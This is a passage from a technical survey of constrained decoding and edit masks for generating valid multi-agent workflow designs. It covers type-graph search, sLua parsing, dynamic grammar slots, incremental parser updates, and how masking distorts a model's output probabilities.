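drafts = StepByStep[5](question)
final  = SelfCritic(drafts
```

`drafts` is a list of five answers, but `SelfCritic` takes one. The components supply the edges of the type graph:

```
list of answers ──MajorityVoter──> one answer
list of answers ──Consensus──────> one answer
list of answers ──Debate[2]──────> list of answers
```

The constrainer rejects a closing bracket after `drafts`, just as it rejects the bare `num`. It allows `.MajorityVoter()`, which converts the list to one answer. It also allows `.Debate[2]()`, since a voter can still follow. If the library contained neither `MajorityVoter` nor `Consensus`, the search would find no route from the list to one answer, so the argument to `SelfCritic` could not start with `drafts`.

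When there are only two kinds of value, the three-state machine for Singh and colleagues' grammar does the same job as the search with less computation. The search is more useful when there are more kinds, because it takes the types from the component library. A grammar that sorts components by input and output needs up to 100 categories for ten kinds of value, such as text, tables and images. Named results also let a component use any earlier result, which the grammar's straight-line notation does not allow.

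The argument about literal values doesn't cover a component with a second input that the model can't write as text, such as an open database connection. For such a component, the search would have to check that the design already contains a value of that type, or it could approve a route that no design can take.

### Context-sensitive parsing for sLua

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* considers a video game in which a language model writes scripts for new character abilities during play, and the game engine runs them without a programmer's review. The scripts are in sLua, a small, strongly typed variant of Lua.

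The constrainer for sLua combines many small grammars, one for each construct of the language. The grammar for string expressions, for example, accepts one or more parts with the joining operator `..` between them. Each part is either quoted text, a smaller string expression in brackets, or a placeholder for a variable or function call that yields a string. When the parser reaches a placeholder, it starts a child parser and gives it the names in scope that can lead to a string, which it finds by searching a type graph. If the next piece of text could belong to several constructs, several children run side by side. The result is a tree of parsers that grows and shrinks as the model writes:

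1. The parsers at the ends of the branches produce a regular expression, a pattern that describes every legal next segment.
2. The model writes a segment under a mask for that pattern.
3. Each branch reads the segment, and the constrainer removes the branches that can't.
4. When a declaration or block ends, the constrainer updates its record of names and scopes.

Each pattern must show where its segment ends, so a text that matches the pattern must not be the start of a longer text that also matches. The pattern for a whole number, one or more digits, breaks this rule because another digit could always follow. The constrainer therefore adds the symbols that may come after the number, such as `;` or `+`, and the segment ends when the model writes one of them.

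sLua requires a type in every variable declaration, as in `local range: number = 5;`. Because the type comes before the value, the constrainer starts only the parsers for that type. This keeps the tree small enough for the parsing time to grow in proportion to the length of the script, provided that the number of names in scope and the depth of nesting stay below a fixed limit.

One of the paper's failure cases shows what the record of scopes adds. Without the constraint, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder wrote three functions that each had a parameter called `user`, and then this line outside them:

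```
local range: number = 6 + user.GetTalentLevel();
```

Writing `user` after `6 +` is valid syntax, but `user` exists only inside the functions. The constrainer's pattern allowed only the three functions, two global tables, numbers, signs and an opening bracket at that point, so the model could not have written `user` there.

### What sLua guarantees

A well-typed program can still loop forever or use a value that doesn't exist. The paper proves a stronger result for the game's scripts: every script that the method finishes will terminate and run without errors. The proof depends on several restrictions:

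- Scripts can't handle missing values. To affect a character at some position on the map, a script passes a function to the game engine, which runs it only if there is a character there.
- Scripts have no arrays or other structures that change size, so they can't read past the end of one.
- A function can call only functions defined before it and can't take another function as an argument, which rules out endless recursion.
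- The translation to ordinary Lua stops every `while` loop after 100 rounds, and the game engine limits how many event handlers can trigger one another.

The mask enforces only some of these restrictions, and the software that runs the script enforces the loop and event limits. A loop that stops after 100 rounds may have stopped too early, so a script can terminate without having done its job. The proof also assumes that the game's functions never fail when given arguments of the right type. Typed calculi for running agents make similar assumptions about the tools the agents call.

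According to the paper, the constrainer can still produce every correct sLua program. It avoids the incompleteness of the TypeScript search by restricting the language, which excludes many ordinary Lua programs. Designers could restrict an agent notation in the same way, for instance by fixing the number of debate rounds in advance.

The theorem covers only scripts that the model finishes writing, and in the paper's tests every failure under the constraint was an unfinished script. In one case the model seems to have tried to start a comment with `//`, though sLua has no comments. The parser accepted the first slash as a division sign but rejected the second, and the model then wrote arithmetic until it reached the 1,500-token limit.

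### Names that enter the grammar during writing

Another way to handle names is to start with an ordinary grammar and change parts of it during generation. Zhang and colleagues do this for references, such as a variable in a program, a column in a database query or an option of a command-line tool. Their system keeps an environment, $\Gamma$, that lists every currently available name and its type. These names come from outside sources, such as a database schema or a tool's description, and from declarations the model has already written.

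One of their examples is a program in TileLang, a language for code that runs on graphics processors. The model has declared three memory areas, `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`, and now has to name the first operand of a matrix multiplication. A fixed grammar can say only that an identifier belongs there. With that rule, the mask allowed 32,451 tokens at this point, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote `ictensorA_dsp`, which it had never declared. Zhang and colleagues instead mark the operand as a slot and fill the slot from $\Gamma$ just before the model reaches it:

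```
before:  gemm ::= "T.gemm(" identifier "," …
after:   gemm ::= "T.gemm(" ("A_shared" | "B_shared") "," …
```

`C_local` is missing because it is a different kind of memory area. Without the inner brackets, the vertical bar would mean a choice between two whole rules, and text that matches only half of the intended rule would become legal.

In the configuration file for the five-reasoner design, the same method restricts each slot of an edge to `("r" | "v")` once the file has declared the nodes `r` and `v`. The model then cannot write an edge to `w`. This works for names of any length because the set of declared names is always finite, so an ordinary grammar can list them all.

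Zhang and colleagues prove that the output contains no undeclared names if every position that refers to a name is a slot, every slot has at least one candidate, and every candidate is in $\Gamma$. The proof also assumes that the masking engine applies the grammar exactly. The model can still choose the wrong declared name, for example by adding an edge from the voter back to the reasoner. Stricter slots can prevent some of these mistakes by listing only names of a suitable type, and the guarantee still holds for them.

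They also prove that a finite collection of grammars prepared in advance, with fixed lists of names, can't achieve the same thing. At some point it will either allow an undeclared name or block the model from using a declared one. This is easy to see if the model may invent names, since it can always pick one that is on none of the lists.

More capable models may need such constraints too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote `T.Buffer` instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor` in every unconstrained sample, because a related language uses `T.Buffer`. A model trained on thousands of designs for one agent framework could make the same kind of mistake when writing for another.

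### Rules that arrive after the text

Zhang and colleagues' slots affect only text that the model has not yet written. The same is true of XGrammar-2, which switches to a tool's grammar when the model writes that tool's tag. In both cases, earlier text does not need to be rechecked, but it would need to be if a new rule could begin inside it.

Suppose a model has written `RoleBased[5] ⇒ Debate[2]` in the notation of Singh and colleagues, and someone now registers a component called `Judge`. It reads the transcript of a debate and returns one answer, so it may only come directly after a debate. The new rule is:

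```
MISO → Debate[2] Judge
```

`Judge` should now be a legal next component. But a parser that adds the rule only at the end of the text will not recognize it as legal, because the rule begins with the debate, which the model has already written.

The simple remedy is to build a new parser for the enlarged grammar and have it read the whole text again. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, avoid this by updating the existing parser state. Their system, GramDelta, stores an Earley parser's partly matched rules for every position in the text, along with an index of the positions where each category could begin:

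| Position | Text before it | Categories that could begin here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | `StartSI`, `StartSISO`, `SIMO` |
| 1 | `RoleBased[5]` | `MI`, `MISO`, `MIMO` |
| 2 | `RoleBased[5] ⇒ Debate[2]` | `MI`, `MISO`, `MIMO` |

The new rule defines a `MISO`, so the update proceeds as follows:

1. The index gives positions 1 and 2 as the places where a `MISO` could begin, and GramDelta adds the new rule at both.
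2. From position 1, the rule expects `Debate[2]`. The text has exactly that, so the parser moves the rule forward to position 2, where it now expects `Judge`.
3. From position 2, the rule expects another `Debate[2]`, which was already legal.
4. Nothing else follows from these additions, so the update ends, and `Judge` joins the mask.

Position 0 stays as it was. In a long text with a small change, most of the parser's earlier work survives this way. Hua and colleagues prove that the result always matches that of a full rebuild. In their experiments, the median update was 10.7 to 11.5 times faster than with the best method that rebuilds the parser state. Part of the speedup comes from computing masks without compiling stored masks for each new grammar, as GramDelta does.

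The method handles only additions. Adding rules to a context-free grammar never makes a valid text invalid, so the model can still complete whatever it has written. Removing a rule can make that impossible. If someone withdrew `Debate` from the library at this point, no continuation could make the design valid, and the system would have to delete some of the text or let the old use stand. Tools can disappear while an agent is running, and names go out of scope whenever a program leaves a block, so a practical system also needs to handle removals.

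### Edges that name later nodes

All these methods check a reference against what the model has already written or what the environment supplies. This creates a problem when a language allows forward references, meaning references to things that the text declares later. These two TypeScript functions are valid, and each calls the other:

```
function isEven(n: number): boolean { return n === 0 || isOdd(n - 1); }
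function isOdd(n: number): boolean { return n !== 0 && isEven(n - 1); }
```

Mündler and colleagues say that their constrainer does not support using functions before they are declared. It would therefore reject `isOdd` in the first line, and if the functions were swapped, it would reject `isEven` instead. Forward references are a second source of incompleteness, besides the types that the search skips.

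Agent designs run into the same problem. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of the entries in an object, so the five-reasoner design could also begin with its edges:

```
{"edges": [["r", "v"]],
 "nodes": [{"id": "r", "type": "StepByStep", "count": 5},
           {"id": "v", "type": "MajorityVoter"}]}
```

When the model reaches the first edge, the table of declared names is empty, so a strict mask must reject `r`, and with it this valid file. If every design needs at least one edge, the mask must block `"edges"` at the start of the file, because no continuation would satisfy it. In this case, the model can still write the same design by putting the nodes first.

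When the list of candidates is empty, Zhang and colleagues fall back to a looser rule that lets the model write any identifier. Decoding can then continue, but the guarantee against undeclared names no longer holds at that position.

A third option is to postpone the check. The constrainer lets the model write `["r", "v"]`, records that `r` and `v` still need declarations, and prevents the model from closing the list of nodes until both exist. Type checks must also be postponed. Once the model declares `r` as five parallel reasoners, the mask for `v` can allow only components that accept several answers. The constrainer must check that such a component exists before it allows that declaration of `r`, or the model could reach a point with no valid continuation.

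Postponing the check accepts every valid file, but it can turn a wrong name into an extra component. If the model writes `["r", "w"]` when it should write `["r", "v"]`, a strict mask would prevent the error, provided `r` and `v` were already declared and `w` was not. With a postponed check, the file must eventually declare a node called `w`, so the model has to invent a component for it. The finished design is then valid but contains an unwanted component.

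Declaring all nodes before any edge removes the need for forward references. Every name is in the table when the first edge begins, so the mask can allow exactly those names, and any node can connect to any other regardless of their order. This matters most for designs with loops. Suppose a writer sends drafts to a critic and the critic sends comments back. If each component has to list its inputs in its own declaration, the first one must name the second before it is declared. With separate lists of nodes and edges, both components are declared before either connection is written.

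The restriction to earlier names is useful for designs that must not contain loops. If a component can take input only from components declared before it, no cycle can arise, so the mask does not have to track which nodes can reach which others. Every design without a cycle can still be written, because it has at least one order in which each component comes after the ones that feed it. sLua rules out recursion among its functions in the same way.

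A drawback of the nodes-first layout is that the model must choose all its components before connecting any. If it declares five parallel reasoners and closes the list without a voter or another component that can combine their answers, no set of edges will give a valid design. The constrainer therefore has to run its type search before it allows the bracket that closes the node list, and refuse the bracket until the declared components can form a complete system.

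## Rules for building a design edit by edit

A model that writes a design as text must list the nodes and edges in some order and can only add to the end, while a model that edits a graph can insert a component in the middle, remove one or redirect an edge. An edit mask limits these changes to the ones a set of rules permits.

Choosing what the rules should test is less straightforward for graphs than for text. Some graphs are already working designs when half built, while others cannot run until the last edit.

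### Valid at every step, or only completable

An invariant is a property that holds after every step. Edit masks can maintain either of two. Let $D$ be the set of valid designs, and let $G \cdot e$ be the graph that results when edit $e$ changes graph $G$. A mask that keeps every intermediate graph valid allows these edits:

$$A_{\text{valid}}(G) = \{\, e \mid G \cdot e \in D \,\}$$

Construction starts from a valid design and may stop at any time. The system can run and score every intermediate graph. An ordinary checker is enough to compute the mask because it never has to judge an unfinished design.

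If every edit must leave the design valid, small edits may not reach every valid design. In the grammar of Singh and colleagues, for example, a builder that starts from a single reasoner, `StepByStep[1]`, and wants to reach the five-reasoner design needs to add a component that produces several answers and another that reduces them to one. If each edit adds, removes or replaces one component, it can introduce only one of these, and either alone makes the design invalid. The same is true starting from any design that never holds more than one answer at a time, so no sequence of valid edits leads from `StepByStep[1]` to a debate or a vote. The builder needs larger edits, such as one that adds five reasoners together with their voter.

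The other mask requires only that each intermediate graph is completable:

$$A_{\text{comp}}(G) = \{\, e \mid \exists\, e_1, \dots, e_k : G \cdot e \cdot e_1 \cdots e_k \in D \,\}$$

Here $k$ may be zero, and the builder may stop only when the graph is in $D$. Single-component edits are now enough, because the builder can add the five reasoners before their voter. But the system can't run most intermediate graphs, and the constrainer has to determine what later edits could achieve.

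Completability also depends on which edits exist. If the builder can delete components and has unlimited steps, every graph is completable, because the builder can delete everything and start again. Completability starts to matter when the builder can't delete components or has a limited number of edits. With a limit, the mask has to track the fewest edits needed to finish, as a token mask must under a length limit. Otherwise, the builder can end up with an invalid graph that the remaining edits can't fix.

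### The three edits in MoFlow

MoFlow, the workflow generator by Lu and colleagues, starts from an empty graph and has no deletion. It uses three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Effect | Legal when |
|---|---|---|
| `AddOperator` | appends an operator with a width and a role | the width is within bounds and the depth stays within the limit |
| `AddControl` | puts an operator inside a branch or a loop | the width is within bounds and the depth stays within the limit |
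| `Terminate` | closes the workflow | the graph is not empty and its last operator emits an answer |

No edit is legal after `Terminate`. MoFlow calls a component an operator, and each benchmark has its own small pool of operators. The pool for SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs to repair, consists of `Generate`, `Localize`, `PatchRepair`, `Ensemble` and `Custom`. The depth limit is four on SWE-Bench and six on the other benchmarks.

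A branch runs one operator several times in parallel and keeps the best result. A single edit adds both the parallel attempts and the step that chooses between them. A loop refines a result for a set number of rounds, so it always ends. The repetition happens inside one node, so the graph needs no cycle.

At each partial workflow, a language model proposes up to four edits, and a tree search selects one based on the estimated value of the result. A second model call then writes up to three versions of the new operator's role, such as "code verifier". The role is a free-text slot, so the legality rules do not restrict what the operator can be told to do. Partial workflows with the same structure share one node in the search tree, even if different edits produced them.

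### A workflow that can neither grow nor close

Lu and colleagues call an edit legal only if it yields a valid workflow, which sounds like validity at every step. But their rules also permit partial workflows that end in an analysis step, and nobody could run those for an answer. What the rules need to maintain is completability, and on SWE-Bench they can fail to do so. Suppose that `Localize` only finds the faulty code, as its name suggests, and that the search has built this:

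```
Localize ──> PatchRepair ──> Ensemble ──> Localize
```

The workflow has reached the depth limit of four, so `AddOperator` is illegal. `AddControl` with another operator would also exceed the limit. `Terminate` is illegal because the last operator, `Localize`, doesn't produce an answer, and putting a loop around it wouldn't change that. Every edit so far followed the rules, but the workflow can no longer be finished.

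The paper describes no lookahead that would prevent this. Its legality rules apply to the graph that an edit produces and don't cover whether enough depth remains to finish it. The proposal prompt includes an instruction that the last operator before `Terminate` must produce the required answer, but at depth four it is too late to follow it.

MoFlow looks ahead to estimate how good a partial workflow is once the search has reached it. A neural network predicts the workflow's accuracy, robustness and consistency. When the network's uncertainty is high, the online version of MoFlow completes the workflow in up to three ways, runs the results and uses their scores instead of the predictions. This doesn't remove any edit from the list beforehand, and in a dead end there would be no way to complete the workflow.

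The missing rule is simple. MoFlow's conditions let any operator follow any other, and every pool contains `Generate`, which emits an answer. A partial workflow below the depth limit can therefore always finish with `Generate` and `Terminate`. With depth limit $H$,

$$G \text{ is completable} \iff \text{depth}(G) < H \ \text{ or the last operator emits an answer}$$

Requiring the operator at depth $H$ to emit an answer is enough. This excludes no finished workflow, because a finished workflow of depth $H$ must end in such an operator.

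Without it, a dead end would waste part of the search, but it would not make MoFlow return an invalid workflow as long as the system chooses among workflows it has run. The offline version is riskier because it runs no workflows during the search and relies on predictions. The network learns from executed workflows, which never include dead ends, so no training example shows a dead end as a failure. The search also credits each node with the best outcomes predicted anywhere below it, so an overly high prediction for a dead end could make the edits leading to it look better than they are. Whether this happens depends on how the software handles a state with no legal edits, which the paper does not specify.

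### Typed graphs and six operators

*MermaidFlow* (2025) aims to keep workflows valid at every step. It represents them in Mermaid, a text language for drawing diagrams, extended with node types for agents. Each node has an identifier, a type and attributes such as a role. The type specifies the node's input, $T_{\text{in}}$, and output, $T_{\text{out}}$. Edges are labelled with what passes along them, such as the original problem. Every workflow has a `PROBLEM` node where the task enters and a `RETURN` node where the answer leaves.

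The search begins with a working workflow and produces new ones by evolution, that is, by changing or combining earlier workflows that scored well. The paper defines six operators for this:

| Operator | Change | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Node substitution | changes a node's attributes, such as its prompt | the node keeps its type |
| Node addition | inserts a node into an existing edge | its input and output types match those of its neighbours |
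| Edge rewiring | replaces one end of an edge with another node | the output type at the start matches the input type at the end |
| Node deletion | removes the middle node of a path and joins its neighbours | the neighbours' types match |
| Subgraph mutation | replaces a part of the graph with another part | both parts have the same input and output types |
| Crossover | swaps parts of two workflows at a shared node | the results still satisfy the type and interface rules |

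The central claim of *MermaidFlow*, Lemma 1, is that workflows edited with these operators stay within the space of valid workflows. If the starting workflow is valid and each operator preserves validity, then by induction every later workflow is valid. According to the paper, this space excludes cyclic and disconnected graphs by construction.

### Redirecting an edge backwards

The induction is correct, but edge rewiring does not preserve validity under its stated condition. Consider three nodes in a row that all take text and return text:

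```
before:   PROBLEM ──> a ──> b ──> c ──> RETURN

after:    PROBLEM ──> a <─> b       c ──> RETURN
```

The edit redirects `b`'s outgoing edge from `c` to `a`. The type condition holds because `b` returns text and `a` takes text. But `a` and `b` now each need the other's output, and `c` no longer receives any input. The result is cyclic and disconnected, so the operators can produce a design outside the space, contrary to the lemma.

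The lemma is about constraint-preserving operators. Under a narrower reading, where an operation counts as one only if its result is valid, the lemma is true by definition. A program would then still have to check every result, and the type conditions alone would guarantee little.

Two conditions on the graph would repair this form of rewiring. Suppose an edit redirects the edge $u \to v$ to $u \to w$ in a valid acyclic graph:

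1. No path may lead from $w$ to $u$, or the new edge would close a cycle.
2. $v$ must keep at least one other input, or it and possibly the nodes after it would be cut off from `PROBLEM`.

Together with the type condition, these conditions keep the graph acyclic and every node connected. No path leads from $w$ back to $u$, so the route from $w$ to `RETURN` can't use the old edge, and $u$ can still reach `RETURN` through $w$. If $v$ combines several answers, it must keep at least two inputs, because a vote over one answer is pointless.

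The repaired rule is much stricter. In a straight chain, each node has only one input, so the mask would block every redirection to a new target. Because every step must stay valid, reordering the nodes then takes a larger edit, such as replacing the whole chain.

### What the separate checker catches

*MermaidFlow* makes its edits by prompting a language model with one or two earlier workflows and a request for a change. The model then writes the whole new graph as text. The paper acknowledges that this text sometimes breaks the rules, so a checker examines it afterwards. The method is therefore closer to proposing and validating than to an edit mask, although the paper describes its candidates as valid by construction.

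The paper's appendix lists two kinds of check. The Mermaid compiler tests the syntax. A second program then extracts the nodes and edges and tests five conditions:

- `PROBLEM` and `RETURN` exist.
- Each node lies on paths from `PROBLEM` and to `RETURN`.
- These two nodes have the interface type.
- All other nodes have known types.
- Each node that combines solutions has at least two inputs.

The second condition catches the example with `a`, `b` and `c`, since `c` is unreachable from `PROBLEM`. The fifth catches a subtler case. Suppose two solvers, `s1` and `s2`, feed a node that combines their answers, and an edit redirects the output of `s2` to `s1`. All nodes remain connected and there is no cycle, but the combining node now has only one input.

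None of the five conditions tests for cycles directly, and some cyclic graphs pass them all. For example, take four ordinary nodes with these edges:

```
before:   PROBLEM→a   a→b   b→c   b→d   c→d   d→RETURN
after:    PROBLEM→a   a→b   b→c   b→a   c→d   d→RETURN
```

The edit redirects `b→d` to `b→a`. Every node is still reachable from `PROBLEM` and can still reach `RETURN`, so the graph passes the connection test. It would also compile, because Mermaid flowcharts may contain loops. But the graph doesn't specify how many times `a` and `b` should repeat, or what `a` should use as its second input on the first round.

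The order of checking and judging also matters, and the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, all candidates pass the checks before another model call judges which is best. In the appendix's pseudocode, the judge selects one candidate first, and only that one goes to the checker. If it fails, the model tries again with the faulty graph and the error messages. After the last permitted attempt, the procedure returns the most recent graph even if every attempt has failed, and a language model translates that graph into Python for evaluation. Checking the graph once more before returning it, and using the parent workflow if it fails, would prevent this. The paper reports that over 90% of its workflows became valid Python, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

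### Edits chosen by a trained network

*FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) chooses edits with a generative flow network, a neural network trained to build objects step by step and to produce better ones more often. The workflow starts as a root node. At each step, a program constructs the set of valid edits and the network samples one, which adds an operator and connects it to the graph. A language model runs the finished workflow but doesn't choose its structure.

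The target is that each workflow $W$ comes up with a probability proportional to its reward $R(W)$, which is its score minus a penalty for cost. Many workflows can arise in several orders. For instance, the network could build the left of two parallel branches before or after the right one. If a sampler ignored this, workflows with more building orders could come up more often for that reason alone. The method therefore also trains a backward policy, $P_B$, which gives a probability for undoing each edit. In its basic form, without intermediate rewards, training aims for this balance along every route $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n = W$:

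$$Z \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} P_F(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = R(W) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} P_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1})$$

$P_F$ is the probability of the forward edit and $Z$ is a constant. The backward products add up to one over all routes that lead to $W$, so the total probability of $W$ is $R(W)/Z$ regardless of how many routes there are.

Wang and colleagues add rewards for individual steps, because a single score at the end gives little information about which edits helped. One reward favours unfamiliar structures, and others favour connections that bring together useful and varied messages. These rewards enlarge the backward factors, so a workflow built through well-rewarded steps gets more probability than its final reward alone would give it.

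The paper's algorithm uses a set of valid edits but doesn't define which edits belong to it. The workflows are acyclic, so the set would have to exclude any edit that closes a cycle. Building ends when the network picks the `EarlyStop` operator or reaches the maximum number of steps. If `EarlyStop` is always available, every intermediate graph must already be usable, which is a stricter requirement than being acyclic.

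The published operator code lowers that requirement by making the components tolerate empty inputs. When no earlier solution reaches the voting operator, the code puts a placeholder for an empty list in the prompt and calls the model anyway. The testing operator returns a failed test if it receives an empty solution. These defaults prevent crashes, but they weaken what structural validity means, because a design can count as valid even if it includes a step that serves no purpose, such as a vote without candidates.

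### Feedback after a rejected edit

*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained language model as the designer and lets it propose edits freely. In each turn, the designer writes brief reasoning and one edit. The edit can add or delete an operator, change its type, set its prompt, or create a parallel, conditional or looping structure. A program that the paper calls a canvas holds the current graph. It parses the edit, checks it against the constraints and returns a message with the outcome, the reason for any failure and suggested repairs. The designer reads this message before its next edit.

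Like *ComfySearch*, FlowSteer uses a validator with error messages instead of a mask. The model can get out of dead ends by deleting operators. If MoFlow could delete the last `Localize` in its stuck workflow, it could put `Generate` there and finish. This works only while turns remain, because FlowSteer stops after a fixed number of turns even if the model hasn't issued `finish`.

Training adds a softer constraint. The designer earns the reward for a correct answer only if its graph also meets the structural requirements, so it learns to satisfy them. The paper also uses a "token mask", which excludes the canvas's messages from the training update but doesn't restrict what the model can write.

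Removing the canvas lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 81.25% to 73.44%. This supports using the canvas, but no ablation replaced it with an edit mask, so the results don't show whether explaining faulty edits works better than preventing them. The two methods could be combined, with a mask to exclude edits that have known structural faults and feedback to cover problems that appear only when an operator runs.

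### Masks for edits with several parts

An edit usually involves more than one choice. FlowSteer's designer picks the type of edit and then its content, and an `AddOperator` edit in MoFlow needs an operator, a width and a role. A system can list all complete combinations, or it can mask each choice in turn. The second method keeps the lists short, but an early choice can leave no valid option for a later one in the same edit.

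Suppose a builder for MoFlow's workflows chooses the edit type first. At depth three of four, with `Localize` as the last operator, the builder should offer `AddOperator`, but must then list only operators that emit an answer. At full depth, it must remove `AddOperator` from the list of edit types, because no operator could complete the edit. In a straight chain, no edge can be redirected to a legal new target, so the mask must remove that option before the model selects an edge.

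A partial choice, like a partial design, is therefore allowed only if it can be completed. Roles don't need this check because any wording gives a legal edit.

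## How masking changes the model's probabilities

Token masks and edit masks allow any choice that can still lead to a valid design, however unlikely the model is to reach one from there. They do not distinguish a component that the model would nearly always follow with something illegal from one that it would nearly always continue correctly. Masking can therefore produce valid designs in very different proportions from those the model produces without it, an effect called distribution distortion.

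### Conditioning on a valid result

Suppose a model writes many designs without a mask, and a validator throws away the invalid ones. The remaining designs follow the model's distribution conditioned on validity. A valid design that the model wrote twice as often as another is still twice as common after filtering.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show how to sample from this distribution one token at a time. Let $c(s)$ be the probability that the model, continuing the text $s$ without a mask, ends with a valid text. The probability that the next token is $v$, given that the result will be valid, is then

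$$p(v \mid y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})\; c(y_{<t} \circ v)}{\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid y_{<t})\; c(y_{<t} \circ w)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability that the model writes $v$ and then finishes a valid text. The denominator sums this probability over all possible next tokens, which gives $c(y_{<t})$, the probability that the model finishes a valid text from the current text.

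Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text $y$ gives $p(y)/c(\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty text, because the factor $c$ in each numerator cancels the next denominator. Every valid text's probability is divided by the same $c(\varepsilon)$, so the ratios between these probabilities don't change.

Masking uses the same formula but replaces $c$ with 1 for every token that can lead to a valid text and with 0 for the rest. The factors then no longer cancel. If $m_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$, a valid text of $n$ tokens comes up with probability

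$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n}$$

Masking divides each allowed text's original probability by a number specific to that text. The probability rises by the largest factor for texts along which the model would most likely have broken the rules without the mask.

### Two examples

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar, adapted from Park and colleagues, accepts only `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1, so there are 17 valid strings. If the model picks each digit with probability 1/2, all strings are equally likely, and each valid one should have a probability of 1/17.

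Under the mask, both digits are legal at the start, so the model writes 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros. `00000` therefore gets a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 strings share the rest. The exact formula avoids this because a model that has written 0 adds four more zeros only once in 16 attempts:

$$p(0 \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16}}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac{1}{17}$$

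Park and colleagues saw the same problem with a real model. They prompted Mixtral for a binary string that ends with 1. About 90% of its strings did so without a mask, but only 30% did with a mask for this grammar, because the model kept starting with 0 and then had to write `00000`.

The same can happen with a design. Suppose a model starts with `StepByStep[1]` (one reasoner) or `StepByStep[5]` (five reasoners), each with probability 0.5. After `StepByStep[1]`, its continuation is valid 90% of the time. After `StepByStep[5]`, its continuation is valid only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time it writes `SelfCritic`, which is illegal there because it takes only one answer.

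| First component | Model's probability | Chance of a valid result | Probability under the mask | Exact conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `StepByStep[1]` | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.989 |
| `StepByStep[5]` | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.011 |

The last value is $0.005 / (0.005 + 0.45)$, or about 1.1%. Half of the masked designs start with five reasoners, compared with one in 91 of the valid designs the model writes without masking.

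### How large the gap can be

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking gives the exact probabilities at a step only if $c$ is the same for all allowed tokens. It also limits the error when $c$ varies. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

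If $P$ is the masked distribution and $Q$ is the exact one, the divergence at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest $c$ to the smallest. In the design example, this limit is $\log 90 \approx 4.5$, and the actual divergence is about 1.57. Most words inside a role prompt barely change the chance of a valid design, so the mask does little harm there. The choice of a component can change that chance far more.

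In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for the model Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings. It was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, for strings of balanced brackets 16 symbols long and at most three levels deep.

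Without masking, the model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid bracket string. Conditioning on validity therefore compares texts that are all extremely unlikely, and their relative probabilities may be a poor guide to which text would be useful. A large distance shows that masking has changed the distribution, but not that it has made the outputs worse.

The simplest way to sample exactly is to discard each invalid text and start again. In the design example, 45.5% of unmasked designs are valid, so this takes 2.2 attempts on average. In the bracket example, it would take about ten million. If a system shows the model an error message before the next attempt, the prompt changes, so the system no longer samples from the same distribution.

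Computing $c$ directly would avoid the repeated attempts, but Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a broad class of search problems. Exact computation is still practical for small finite languages, and on JSON languages with up to 2,000 strings their exact correction closed the gap. Short agent designs may fall within this range. Singh and colleagues' grammar allows only 58 designs of up to three components, so a program could have the model score all of them and draw one with probability proportional to its score. This works only if something else writes the role prompts, because a free-text slot has too many possible contents to list.

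### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates $c$ from the texts it has already drawn:

1. It assumes that $c$ is 1 for every completable text, so the first draw is the same as ordinary masking.
2. Along the text it draws, it records how much probability the model gave to illegal tokens at each step.
3. It works back from the end of the text and lowers the estimate at each point to the average over the next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
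4. It uses the new estimates for the next draw.

If the first draw in the binary example is `00000`, the estimate for the text `0` falls from 1 to 1/16. The probability that the second draw starts with `0` is then 1/17, which is correct. If the first draw starts with `1` instead, it gives no information about the `0` branch, so the second draw is still equally likely to start with `0` or `1`.

The estimates are never below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the exact distribution. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp may need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When there are many different errors, ASAp has to discover each one and becomes nearly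 as slow as discarding and retrying.

Before it converges, ASAp can be less accurate than a plain mask. Suppose two first components each lead to a valid design 10% of the time, so that masking is exact. After one draw, ASAp's estimate of that chance may drop to 0.1 for the component it used and stay at 1 for the other. The next draw would pick the other component 91% of the time. This may be why ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars that Özgü and colleagues tested, with a limit of 100 samples per grammar. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) still found a slightly higher average divergence for ASAp than for masking, with 2,000 samples for most problems.

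A user who needs one design gets no benefit at all, since ASAp's first draw is an ordinary masked one.

### Going back to an earlier choice

AdapTrack makes the correction while the model is still writing the first text. In one example, a program needs the rank of a matrix and uses version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Without masking, the model gives `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.44%, but this version no longer has that function. The correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, gets 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else, gets 0.20%.

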